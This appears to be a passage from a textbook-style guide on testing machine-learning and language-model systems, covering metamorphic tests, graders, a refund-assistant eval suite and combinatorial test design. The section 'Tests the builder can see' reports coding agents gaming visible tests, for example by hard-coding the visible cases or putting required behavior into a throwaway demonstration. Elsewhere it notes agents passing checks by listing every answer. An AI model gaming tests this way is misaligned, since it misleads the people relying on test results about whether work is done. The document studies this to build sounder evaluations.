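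Cho and colleagues inspected more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real errors. *LLMORPH* (2026), a description of the software they used, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was the transformation. One program that simulates typing errors turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a model could reasonably misread. Replacing "great" with "superb" may rightly raise a sentiment score, so a relation that works for labels can fail for scores. Other false alarms arose when the software compared outputs. It measured how similar two answers were in meaning, and sometimes failed to recognize that two differently worded answers both meant "unknown".

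Metamorphic tests also miss errors, because a model can be consistently wrong. Cho and colleagues used data with known answers, so they could count these cases. In about 27% of all tests, the model's answer to the original input was wrong but the relation held. In another 10%, that answer was wrong and the relation failed, so the relations missed nearly three quarters of the wrong answers to original inputs. In a further 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, often because the model got the altered input wrong, an error that labels for the original inputs would not have revealed.

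For the two-number refund model, a sensible relation is that raising a positive amount must never turn a refusal into an approval. The model passes every such test because its approval probability always falls as the amount rises. But it approves refunds of up to $102, and no comparison of this kind can reveal that the limit should be $100. Metamorphic tests therefore supplement but can't replace tests at the boundary. Terragni suggests rerunning the same relations whenever the model or its prompt changes to see whether the failure rate rises, since a steady share of false alarms does less harm in such a comparison.

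*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests agents, which are language models that act over several steps by using tools. It compares the results of their actions, because comparing the wording of two replies makes little sense for an agent. If two requests ask for the same flight in different words, both must end with a confirmed reservation for the right passenger, whatever the agent writes or does along the way. Gupta gave agents 20 tasks, such as booking travel and processing returns, then repeated them with reworded requests, irrelevant details and corrections halfway through. With these changes, the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. Each figure comes from 160 runs, half of them with simulated tool failures, so the drop amounts to 14 more failed runs.

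### Preconditions and postconditions

Many requirements concern one output at a time, like SMIRK's rule about imminent collisions. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) write such requirements in a fixed form: if a precondition holds for the input, the model shall satisfy a postcondition. For example, if a vehicle is less than 10 meters ahead in the same lane, the model shall not accelerate. This postcondition rules out positive acceleration without specifying an exact value, so one line of code can check it.

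This requirement comes from a Virginia law against following too closely and is deliberately weaker than the law. Ten meters is closer than the state's guidance ever allows, and the law may also require braking. So a model that breaks the requirement also breaks the law, but it may still follow too closely even if it meets the requirement.

The harder part is finding images that satisfy the precondition, because no simple rule defines "in the same lane" in terms of pixels. Mozumder and colleagues proceeded in four steps:

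1. They labeled the training images with terms such as "within 10 meters" and "in the same lane", mostly by automatic means.
2. They selected the images that satisfied the precondition and used them to adapt an existing image generator.
3. The generator produced 1,000 new images for each requirement.
4. They ran the model on these images and counted the outputs that broke the postcondition.

They tried this on 19 requirements for models that recognize handwritten digits, detect eyeglasses in portraits or drive a simulated car, and found failures for 17 of them. They report that false alarms made up less than 11.5% of all tests, not of the failures alone.

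The difference matters for a requirement that the car accelerate if the light is green and no vehicle is within 10 meters ahead. False alarms came to 11.3% of the tests. In all 30 failures that the researchers inspected, a vehicle was within 10 meters, so the car was right not to accelerate. They removed images with vehicles 16 to 25 meters ahead from the generator's training data and ran the test again. The new test produced one failure in 1,000, and that image didn't satisfy the precondition either.

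Another requirement was itself wrong. It said the car must slow down if a red or yellow light controls its lane, and the model often violated it. The failing images showed red lights a long way down the road. Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding a distance limit to the requirement, such as 25 meters. A failed test can point to a fault in the model, the test input or the requirement, and somebody has to look at examples to find out which.

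### Code, model and human graders

A postcondition on acceleration is easy to check in code, but a requirement such as "the reply must explain the decision clearly" is not. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, calls whatever scores part of a trial a "grader", where a trial is one attempt by the agent at a test case. The grader can be code, another model or a person. It can score the transcript (the full record of messages and tool use) or the outcome (the state the agent leaves behind). An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation is in the airline's database.

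Grading by code is fast, cheap and consistent, and it suits outputs with a definite form, such as a database entry or a program that must run. But it can reject valid answers that the tester did not foresee. A grader that accepts only "$100.00" will reject "100 dollars". Loosening the check can cause the opposite error. A grader that searches the reply for the word "approved" will accept "your refund was not approved". Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that faulty text matching inflated scores on WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, by 5.2%. They also warn that an agent can pass such a check by listing every possible answer.

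A model grader judges an output against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. It can accept many different wordings and assess qualities such as tone. But its verdicts can vary between runs, it costs more than code, and a vague rubric makes it inconsistent. Anthropic recommends grading each criterion in a separate model call and letting the grader answer "unknown" when it doesn't have enough evidence. Zhu and colleagues add that the grader should withstand outputs written to mislead it.

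Subject experts provide the standard for judging other graders, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Anthropic therefore advises grading with code where possible and models where necessary, and using people mainly to check the model graders.

### Checking a model grader against people

The check begins with two people grading the same sample of replies without seeing each other's verdicts, then discussing the cases on which they differ. If they often disagree, the rubric needs revising before anyone blames the model. Anthropic's criterion for a good test case is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The model then grades the same replies, and the tester counts how often it disagrees with the two people.

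Suppose the refund shop does this with 100 replies:

| | People: pass | People: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model grader: pass | 88 | 6 |
| Model grader: fail | 2 | 4 |

The grading model agrees with the human graders on 92 of the 100 replies, but a grader that passed every reply would agree with them on 90. The model caught only four of the ten bad replies.

Cohen's kappa, which compares two graders on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement to be expected if the two graded independently but kept their overall pass rates. Here, the model passes 94% and the people pass 90%, so the expected agreement is 0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.852. Kappa is then

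κ = (0.92 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852) ≈ 0.46

The shop should also look at the two kinds of error separately, because passing a reply that promises a nonexistent refund may be worse than failing a polite one.

Next, the shop reads the eight disputed replies and revises the rubric. "Is the reply helpful?" might become "Does the reply state the amount refunded?" The shop then needs a new sample for the final check, because it revised the rubric to fit replies in the old one. Developers keep a test set apart from the validation set for the same reason. The new sample should also include more bad replies, since ten give only a very rough estimate of how many the grader catches.

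Anthropic wants the grades given by models to differ little from those given by experts, but it doesn't set a numerical limit. Anthropic considers occasional human review enough once the grader is reliable. Descript, which makes video-editing software, for example, moved from manual grading to model graders with criteria written by its product team, and people still check the grades periodically.

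### A test suite for a refund assistant

Suppose the shop now replaces its refund page with an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads a customer's message and can look up an order, verify the customer's identity, pay a refund, or hand the request to an employee. The shop wants it to pay refunds of up to $100 and hand requests for larger ones to an employee.

As with zero and negative amounts earlier, writing the tests reveals cases the policy does not cover. If a customer with a $150 order asks for two $75 refunds, each is below the limit. The shop decides that the limit applies to the total refunded for one order, so a customer with two orders of $60 and $70 may have both refunded. The shop also decides that the assistant must verify a customer's identity before it pays anything or reveals order details.

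| Request | Refunds paid | Handed to an employee | Reply must |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99.99, verified customer | $99.99 | no | confirm the amount |
| $100.00, verified customer | $100.00 | no | confirm the amount |
| $100.01, verified customer | none | yes | say that an employee will decide |
| $150 for one order, as two payments of $75 | none | yes | say that an employee will decide |
| $40, customer fails the identity check | none | no | ask for proof of identity and reveal nothing about the order |
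| $60 for a broken lamp, verified but angry customer who threatens a bad review | $60.00 | no | confirm the amount |
| $60 and $70 for two separate orders, verified customer | $60.00 and $70.00 | no | confirm both amounts |

The last two rows check that the assistant is not too suspicious, for the same reason that SMIRK had a limit on ghost braking. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in its Claude chatbot, and tested it both on questions that required a search and on questions it should answer without one.

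Each trial starts with a fresh copy of a test database that contains customers and orders but no refunds. When the conversation ends, ordinary code compares the final state with the table:

```
def grade_state(db, expected_refunds, expected_handovers):
    paid = {}
    for refund in db.refunds:
        paid[refund.order] = paid.get(refund.order, 0) + refund.cents
    handed_over = {case.order for case in db.cases}
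    return paid == expected_refunds and handed_over == expected_handovers
```

For the split request, the expected result is no refunds and one handover, for that order. A single payment of $75 fails the test, and so does a refund on somebody else's order, because the function checks every refund in the database.

Anthropic's guide sketches a refund test that requires an identity check and a refund call for at most $100. This works for the single refund in the guide's example. In the shop's suite, both halves of the split request would pass, because the test checks each payment separately while the shop's limit applies to their sum. A harder version of the case splits the request across two conversations. The database then starts with a $75 refund from the day before, and the total must still be $75 at the end.

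If the code checked only payments, an assistant that did nothing would pass three of the seven requests, because those should end without a refund. Zhu and colleagues found this fault in the airline tasks of τ-bench, a well-known test of customer-service agents. Some of those tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed, and the right outcome is an unaltered database. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the shop's suite, the check on handovers catches the silent assistant in the two cases that require one. The assistant still passes the database check for the unverified customer, so the shop has to grade the reply as well.

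A model grader reads each reply together with the final state of the database and checks separately whether the reply gives the right amount, whether it promises a refund that isn't in the database, and whether it reveals anything about an unverified customer's order. An assistant that pays the $60 but tells the customer that the shop has refused the request should fail, even though the database is right.

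Testing the identity check also requires looking at the transcript. The final state may be the same whether the assistant verified the customer before or after paying, but verification must come first. Anthropic generally advises against requiring a fixed sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes that the tester did not expect. Here the order is part of the requirement, so the shop should test that verification comes before payment and leave the rest of the route open.

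Finally, the shop can create more test cases by rewording the seven it has. A second language model can play the customer, insist when the assistant declines, or mention an irrelevant holiday. As in Gupta's tests, the required final state stays the same. The shop should also use ordinary code in the refund tool to reject payments over the limit. That would prevent the costliest error, but not a wrongful refusal or a misleading reply.

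### Faults in the tests

A test suite is also software with requirements, and it can be wrong. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on it. The model scored 95% after the grading and tasks were corrected and the harness was changed. Anthropic cites this as an example of how faulty tests can understate a model's performance.

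*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, an account by the benchmark's developers, separates two causes of a rise in Opus 4.5's score. The developers had run all models in their own standard harness. When Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, the score rose from 42% to 78%. Corrections to the tests then raised it to 95%, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the change of harness. The developers do not know why the harness made such a difference. An earlier model, Opus 4.1, scored almost 10 percentage points higher in their harness than in Claude Code.

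The grading faults affected eight tasks. To allow for rounding and random variation, the developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. When all three were identical, the range was a single value, so the grader rejected answers that differed only slightly in the decimals. Anthropic mentions a grader that expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, and the grader rejected answers based on valid readings of them. The developers checked Opus 4.5's answers to the eight tasks by hand and accepted them all. They removed a ninth task because it required data from a web address that no longer worked.

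These faults had gone unnoticed because the best agents scored only about 20% when the developers built the benchmark, and few got far enough to give a right answer in an unexpected form. As agents improve, a growing share of the remaining failures may come from faults in the tests. Anthropic suggests that when a strong model fails a task in all of many trials, the fault is more likely to be in the task than in the model.

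Tests can have boundary errors, just as programs can. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a stated score but the grader required a higher one. Models that stopped at the stated score, as instructed, failed and did worse than models that ignored the target and kept going.

Faults that make a score too high are harder to notice, since developers have less reason to investigate a pass. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, without completing any of them. Short tests can have this kind of fault too. One of Yan's invariance tests on the Titanic data is meant to change a passenger's ticket number, but the code stores the new number under "ticket" when the column is called "Ticket", and Python's names are case-sensitive. The original number stays in place,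 so the test compares the passenger with herself and would pass even if the model relied heavily on ticket numbers.

Two simple checks catch many such faults. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known good answer that must pass every grader. The refund shop can do this by entering the required refunds and handovers by hand and writing a suitable reply. It should also run the suite on an assistant that does nothing and on one that pays every refund request. If either passes a case it should fail, the shop has to fix the test before relying on the real assistant's score.

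## Tests first or failures first

The refund shop wrote its seven test cases before its assistant had answered any customers. Practitioners disagree about whether tests should come first. Some recommend eval-driven development, in which a team writes its evals (tests of an AI system) before the system can pass them. Others recommend error analysis, in which the team runs a rough version, reads its outputs, names and counts the failures, and then writes tests for the ones that matter.

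### The case for tests first

Anthropic's January 2026 guide advises teams to build evals for a planned capability before an agent has it, then improve the agent until it performs well. One argument for this is that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about what the agent should do in edge cases. Writing test cases exposes the disagreement early, as when the shop had to decide whether two $75 refunds on one order break the limit.

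A team that waits too long to write tests may end up "reverse-engineering success criteria from a live system", as Anthropic puts it. Suppose the shop's assistant has been paying split refunds for months. Someone who writes tests from its current behavior may record these refunds as intended. Beck warns against copying a program's output into its tests for this reason.

Tests written early can be useful even while models fail them. Anthropic often builds features that depend on what models may be able to do in a few months. When a new model comes out, the company can rerun a suite that the old model mostly failed and quickly see which of those features now work.

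Yan makes a similar case in *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, in which a team defines success before it develops a feature, measures a simple prompt as a baseline, and runs the same evals after every change. Yan adds that machine-learning teams have worked this way for decades, since they build models against validation and test sets. The comparison holds only partly, because people usually collect the examples in those sets rather than design them.

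### The case for failures first

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evals, answer "Generally no" to the title question of *Should I practice eval-driven development?* (2025). They argue that ordinary software fails in predictable ways, while a language model can fail in endlessly many, so a team cannot foresee what will break. Tests for imagined failures take effort and may measure something that makes no difference to users. They make an exception for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like, such as "never mention competitors". In every case, they want the team to ask whether the failure is serious enough to justify the effort of testing for it.

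*Evals* (2024), on Husain's site hamel.dev, shows how to begin. The developer of a text-message service for people who look after relatives had started writing unit tests and tracking ready-made scores for coherence and fluency, but did not know which part of the service to evaluate. The advice was to read real conversations instead:

1. For each conversation, write down the main thing that went wrong. For example, the assistant suggested respite care without acknowledging that it had discussed this with the user a week earlier.
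2. Give each problem a category, such as memory, personalization or empathy.
3. Look for patterns across the conversations.
4. Write one or two test cases for each problem found, run them, and expand from there.

A fluency score would not catch the repeated suggestion, because the reply may still be fluent. The refund shop's seven tests have similar gaps. None of them checks what the assistant says about when a refund will arrive. If the shop read 100 conversations with a prototype, it might find that nobody tried to split a refund but that the assistant told 11 customers their money would arrive the same day, which the bank cannot do.

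Machine-learning researchers have often skipped this kind of reading. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) examined 200 papers from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021. They observed that evaluations typically included neither error analysis nor concrete examples of what the model did.

Error analysis is weakest on rare failures. If something goes wrong in one conversation out of 1,000, a sample of 100 will miss it about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). Some failures, such as a stranger receiving a customer's address, are also so harmful that the shop should test for them before it sees one.

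In practice, the two camps overlap. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and it began developing its programming tool, Claude Code, with quick changes based on user feedback and added evals later. Yan's cycle starts with looking at data. Both sides would let the shop test its $100 limit on the first day. They disagree more about requirements that nobody can yet state exactly.

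### Criteria that change during grading

People may not know what they want from a model until they have seen what it produces. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) saw this in nine practitioners who had built products on language models, as they report in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar is also a co-author of the "Generally no" advice.) The researchers supplied a task in which a model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence, without extracting hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to assemble a set of automatic checks, using a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to grade outputs as good or bad, and selects the checks that best match those grades.

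The participants' criteria changed as they graded, a change the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they had not expected. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first required every extracted item to be a proper noun and marked down any output that broke this rule. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

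Two participants interpreted the rule about hashtags differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one did not want the company extracted at all, while the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the "#" character and so matched only the second participant's grades. The first participant had worked out the stricter meaning only after grading several outputs. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said a third participant, who was unsure which meaning to adopt.

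Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle all the criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would have helped, because the criteria changed with the outputs, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. That is a broad conclusion to draw from nine people in sessions of about an hour. Most of them worked on a task the researchers had chosen, and people who know their own users may start with firmer criteria.

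The finding also partly supports the other camp. Working out what "no hashtags" means clarifies a requirement. Relaxing "all" to "most" may be sensible, or it may lower the standard to whatever the model happens to achieve, which is the danger in writing tests late. A team can't tell which from the grades alone, so someone has to ask whether the people who will use the output need every item to be a proper noun. A team that changes a criterion should therefore record why and regrade the earlier outputs.

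### Growing the tests alongside the prompt

Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, tried a method that combines the two approaches by starting with a written policy, then developing the tests and the prompt together. Sixteen university students wrote instructions for a model that moderates online comments. The model was supposed to allow criticism but remove personal attacks, slurs and serious unproven allegations. Each student did this once for a campus forum and once for restaurant reviews, with up to ten minutes for each.

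Students using one interface had to think up test comments themselves, while the other interface proposed comments likely to be borderline. When the model misjudged one, the student gave a reason and labeled several similar comments. The software then suggested revised instructions and reran every test collected so far.

The second interface led to larger test sets, averaging 14.2 comments compared with 7.9 for the first. About 52% of those comments exposed an error at some point, compared with 27%. The students then labeled 20 real comments that had not been used in the writing. Lee and Kahng compared these labels with the model's decisions using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both comments wrongly removed and comments wrongly kept. The score averaged 0.69 with the second interface and 0.56 with the first.

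The second interface also generated synthetic comments and suggested wording, so the growing test set cannot account for all of the improvement. A simulation that replaced the students with fixed rules isolates one part of the method. Revising the instructions after a single failed comment, without a reason or similar examples, raised accuracy on the real comments from 40.3% to 42.8%. Adding a reason and similar examples raised it to 50.2%. A failure seems more useful when the team works out what kind of failure it is before changing the prompt.

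### What studies of ordinary software found

None of these studies compares teams that wrote their tests first with teams that wrote them later. Researchers have made that comparison in ordinary software, and the early results favored test-driven development. InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009) describes three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM whose products had 40% to 90% fewer defects per thousand lines of code before release than similar projects. Managers estimated that initial development took 15% to 35% longer, though the teams said lower maintenance costs made up for this.

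Aranda (2012), in *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development*, considers this one of the stronger studies but points out that the teams, at least at Microsoft, had chosen the method themselves. It might not work as well if a manager required it. A 2003 experiment assigned 24 professionals to two groups. According to *TDFlow* (2025), the group that wrote tests first scored 18% higher on functional tests but took 16% longer.

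Later experiments separated the effect of writing tests first from the effect of working in short cycles. *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) reports 12 experiments with 411 participants at four companies and eight universities, comparing test-driven development with writing the tests after the code in equally short cycles. People new to test-driven development produced slightly better code when they tested afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most earlier studies had compared test-driven development with the waterfall method, in which programmers write the code in one long phase and test it at the end. Some of the benefit credited to writing tests first may therefore have come from working in short cycles.

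In *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016) analyzed 82 records of programming tasks by 39 professionals. They measured how long each cycle lasted, how regular the cycles were, and how often the test came before the code. Shorter and steadier cycles went with better code, while the order made no important difference. A drop in cycle length from about 50 minutes, the longest, to the average of eight corresponded to roughly 14 more points on a 100-point scale of correctness. The final statistical model explained only about 12% of the variation in quality.

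These results provide little evidence for or against the main argument for early evals, because the programmers in Fucci and colleagues' study were given fixed requirements in full at the start. Fucci and colleagues acknowledge that writing tests first may help people understand requirements and discover missing ones, and that their study could not detect this. If the finding about short steps carries over to AI systems, it is a reason to rerun the suite after every small change to a prompt, wherever the tests came from.

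### Tests the builder can see

Once tests exist, whoever builds the system can tailor it to pass them. The builder is now often a coding agent, which writes and runs software and may keep revising its code until the tests pass.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents written requirements for building other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agents could check their work on two example cases. The researchers then tested the finished agents on six hidden cases. Eleven of the finished agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. One coding agent had written special code for its two visible cases.

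The hidden cases deliberately covered parts of the requirements that the visible ones left out, so unfinished work explains some of this gap. A second set of tasks, in which the builders had to improve an existing agent, gives a cleaner comparison because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. Scores rose by an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. On one of these tasks, a builder based on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted requests by keyword and wrote separate instructions for the categories it had seen. Its agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

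Visible tests can also be too simple. In *SpecBench* (2026), the visible tests for a database program check each command separately, while the hidden tests combine commands as a real user would. Every model could pass the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew as tasks became more complex. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to write a reusable library. When the agents could run the tests, they passed by putting the required behavior into a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing.

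More rounds of revision do not solve this problem. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), 5.6% to 18.8% of the programs that passed all visible tests failed hidden ones, depending on the method. In one setting, all 55 programs passed the visible tests, so the model had nothing to revise, but five failed the hidden tests.

Hiding every test also causes problems. When Wang and colleagues gave builders no example cases, the resulting PDF translators scored 0 on hidden cases. The average rose to 34.3 with two examples and was 33.2 with four. Agents that make presentation slides averaged 4.2 with no examples, 33.5 with two and 15.2 with four. Each average covers only three builds, so the drop at four examples may be chance, but the benefit of having some examples is large. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) reports that showing a coding agent all the tests raised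 its pass rate from 40.2% to 59.4%. The agent was scored on those same tests, so some of that rise may come from fitting its code to them.

The usual remedy is to show the builder some tests and hold back the rest. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, Rehan (2026) had one model turn a specification into tests and another revise an agent's prompt until it passed the visible ones, which made up 40% to 70% of the total. The hidden tests included rewordings and boundary cases, such as an order exactly at the refund threshold. Rehan tried this on four agents, including one for customer support and one for approving expenses. Eleven of 12 runs produced a prompt that passed all the visible tests, and these prompts passed 97% of the hidden tests on average. After Rehan changed the requirements, seven of 12 runs succeeded, and their prompts passed 78% of the hidden tests on average.

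Two of the failed runs had contradictory tests. Rehan explains that vague wording can cause this. For example, one test may require an agent to request clarification when asked about "top customers", while another requires it to answer directly, and no prompt can satisfy both. Writing the tests first revealed the ambiguity, but a person still had to resolve it.

Rehan's hidden tests came from the same specification as the visible ones, so they can show that a prompt fits the visible tests too closely, but not that the specification omits something, such as how long a bank transfer takes. Hidden tests also need replacing, because Rehan recommends moving any that a deployed agent fails into the visible set and revising the prompt again.

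### Which requirements can come first

The refund shop can write a test in advance if it can decide the right outcome without seeing any replies. If the requirement depends on a word such as "clearly", the shop can write only part of the test in advance, and if nobody has thought of the failure, it cannot write any of it.

| Requirement for the refund assistant | When to write the test |
|---|---|
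| Pay no more than $100 per order without an employee | Before building, because the shop sets the figure and code can check it |
| Verify the customer's identity before paying | Before building, because the transcript shows which came first |
| Reveal nothing about an order to an unverified customer | Before building, with more cases as testers find new ways of asking |
| Explain the decision clearly | A rough rubric before building, revised after people have graded some replies |
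| Respond to an angry customer with empathy | Mostly after reading replies; Rehan gives empathy as an example of a quality that resists precise specification |
| Do not promise same-day payment | After the failure turns up in a trial, and from then on as a regression test |

The shop should also decide who may change each requirement. The people who grade replies can refine what "clearly" means if they regrade earlier replies. They should not be able to raise the $100 limit just because the assistant keeps approving $102 refunds. Only whoever set the refund policy can change that limit, and until they do, a $102 refund is a failure.

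## Searching for edge cases

The refund shop now has tests for the requirements it wrote down and the failures its staff have seen. It has to search for other failures, and it can't try every input. A search needs a way to choose the next input and a sign that an input deserves attention, such as a wrong answer, a sudden change in the output or a near miss in a simulator.

### Combinations of conditions

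Some failures occur only when several conditions coincide. Suppose the shop picks five things that vary between requests, with three values for each:

- **Amount requested:** $40.00, $100.00 or $100.01
- **Earlier refunds on the same order:** none, $60.00 or $60.01
- **Identity check:** the customer passes, fails or refuses it
- **Message:** clear, misspelled or in two languages
- **Tone:** polite, angry or joking

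These give 3^5 = 243 combinations. But if a failure depends on only two of the conditions, the shop will meet it as long as every pair of values occurs together in some test. There are 10 ways to choose two conditions and nine pairs of values for each choice, which makes 90 pairs. One test covers 10 of them, and 11 tests can cover them all:

| Test | Amount | Earlier refunds | Identity check | Message | Tone | Required result |
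|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.01 | none | passes | clear | angry | hand to an employee |
| 2 | $100.00 | $60.01 | passes | clear | polite | hand to an employee |
| 3 | $40.00 | $60.00 | refuses | clear | polite | ask for proof of identity |
| 4 | $40.00 | none | fails | two languages | polite | ask for proof of identity |
| 5 | $40.00 | none | passes | misspelled | joking | pay $40.00 |
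| 6 | $100.01 | $60.00 | fails | misspelled | polite | ask for proof of identity |
| 7 | $40.00 | $60.01 | fails | misspelled | angry | ask for proof of identity |
| 8 | $100.00 | none | refuses | misspelled | angry | ask for proof of identity |
| 9 | $100.00 | $60.00 | passes | two languages | angry | hand to an employee |
| 10 | $100.00 | $60.00 | fails | clear | joking | ask for proof of identity |
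| 11 | $100.01 | $60.01 | refuses | two languages | joking | ask for proof of identity |

Testers call such a table a covering array. This one follows a construction in Colbourn's *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (2004). If 0, 1 and 2 stand for the three values of each condition, test 1 is 2 0 0 0 1, and tests 2 to 5 rotate that row to the right one place at a time. Tests 6 to 10 do the same with 2 1 1 1 0, and test 11 is all twos. Ten tests are too few, according to a computer calculation cited in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025). SMIRK's developers used the same idea to reduce 2,430 combinations to 25 simulator runs.

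The last column shows two weaknesses of this array. Only test 5 requires a payment, so the shop would learn little about wrongful refusals. And only test 7 combines a $40.00 request with an earlier refund of $60.01, which together exceed the limit by one cent. The customer in test 7 fails the identity check, so the assistant should refuse to pay regardless of the total. An assistant that rounds earlier refunds to whole dollars would pass all 11 tests, then wrongly pay a verified customer with the same request and earlier refund.

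That failure depends on three values at once, and the array covers only 110 of the 270 possible triples. Colbourn gives an array of 33 tests that covers every triple, even with a sixth condition. The shop could instead use fewer tests by testing unverified customers separately. With the identity check always passed, nine tests cover every pair of values for the other four conditions, and one of those tests must include the combination that the first array missed.

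The number of conditions a tester needs to combine depends on how many it takes to cause a failure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this between 1999 and 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two conditions caused most software failures, and that six or fewer caused all or nearly all of them. NIST therefore considers testing pairs insufficient and recommends testing combinations of four to six values for strong assurance.

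### Combinations in learned models

NIST's figures come from ordinary software. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) examined combinations in models that answer questions about photographs. Wan and Wang altered each photograph in five ways, such as blurring, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. They applied each alteration at four strengths, which gave 20 versions of each photograph, 20 of each question and 400 combinations of the two. They ran all 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions on four small, openly available models. Because they had recorded every failure, they could calculate how many a smaller set of tests would have found.

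In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when the photograph was slightly blurred, and again when a few letters in the question were wrong. With both changes, it answered "brown". Of the questions on which the two Qwen models passed all 40 single-change tests, they failed 26% to 29% under at least one combination of changes. But they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions, so an average over all tests would have made the models look almost faultless.

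The table shows what share of the affected questions 25 combined tests per question would have found, depending on how the tester chose them.

| Choice of tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering arrays for pairs (average of 64 arrays) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations on which other models failed most often | 80% | 80% |

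The covering arrays treated the type and strength of each change as four separate conditions. They included every pair of conditions but only 25 of the 400 full combinations, and many failures occurred only with a particular combination of all four. Choosing tests from other models' failures worked best, but it requires complete results for those models. Wan and Wang estimate that collecting these results takes at least 327,000 model runs, so the method makes sense mainly for a team that already has results from earlier versions.

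Testing only the strongest changes also missed failures. Of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at full strength, 11% to 14% failed at some milder setting. Wan and Wang created each strength level separately, so a mild set of typing errors could garble a word that the severe set left unchanged.

Combinations of three or more changes to an input soon become too numerous to test. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) predicts their results from tests with one or two changes. If a model's accuracy is 90% on zoomed images, 80% on images with altered contrast and 70% on blurred ones, and the changes act independently, its accuracy with all three should be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%. Tests of pairs show whether the changes plausibly act independently. Often they don't, so TestifAI trains a second model on the results for single changes and pairs to predict the rest. On five image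 and text tasks, its overall error for combinations of three and four changes was below 7%, and it needed 60% to 80% fewer model runs. Because it predicts average accuracy for each combination, testers can use it to choose which combinations to examine, but not to identify the individual inputs that fail.

### Boundaries that nobody wrote down

Boundary-value analysis starts from a stated limit, such as $100. Boundary exploration looks for limits in the program's behavior, whether or not anyone intended them. Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020), in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, compare two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with a ratio of distances:

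distance between the outputs / distance between x₁ and x₂

A high ratio means a small change in the input caused a large change in the output. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the shop's original refund function has a ratio of 0 between $50.00 and $50.01, and a ratio of 1 / 0.01 = 100 between $100.00 and $100.01.

Dobslaw and colleagues tried this on the date functions of the Julia programming language. They started at the latest date Julia officially supports, hundreds of trillions of years in the future, and moved forward one day at a time. At each step they compared the printed dates, and they stopped when a difference was more than three standard deviations above the average. Nothing visibly changed at the official limit, but about 280 days later the printed date had a negative year and a 16-digit month. A person still had to decide whether this was a bug, because a large difference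 shows that the behavior changed but not which behavior is right.

Moving one step at a time can take very long. Zhu and Bayley (2021), in *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, describe a faster search for models that sort inputs into classes:

1. Pick two inputs at random and run the model on both.
2. If the outputs are the same, pick another pair.
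3. If they differ, run the model on the midpoint between the two inputs.
4. Replace one of the two inputs with the midpoint, so that the outputs of the new pair still differ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the two inputs are as close as required.

The two-number refund model approves $50 and refuses $150. It also approves the midpoint, $100, so the search continues between $100 and $150. It refuses $125, so the search continues between $100 and $125. After at most 14 midpoints, the search finds that the model approves $102.00 and refuses $102.01. The shop can then see, without access to the model's internal numbers, that the limit is $2 too high.

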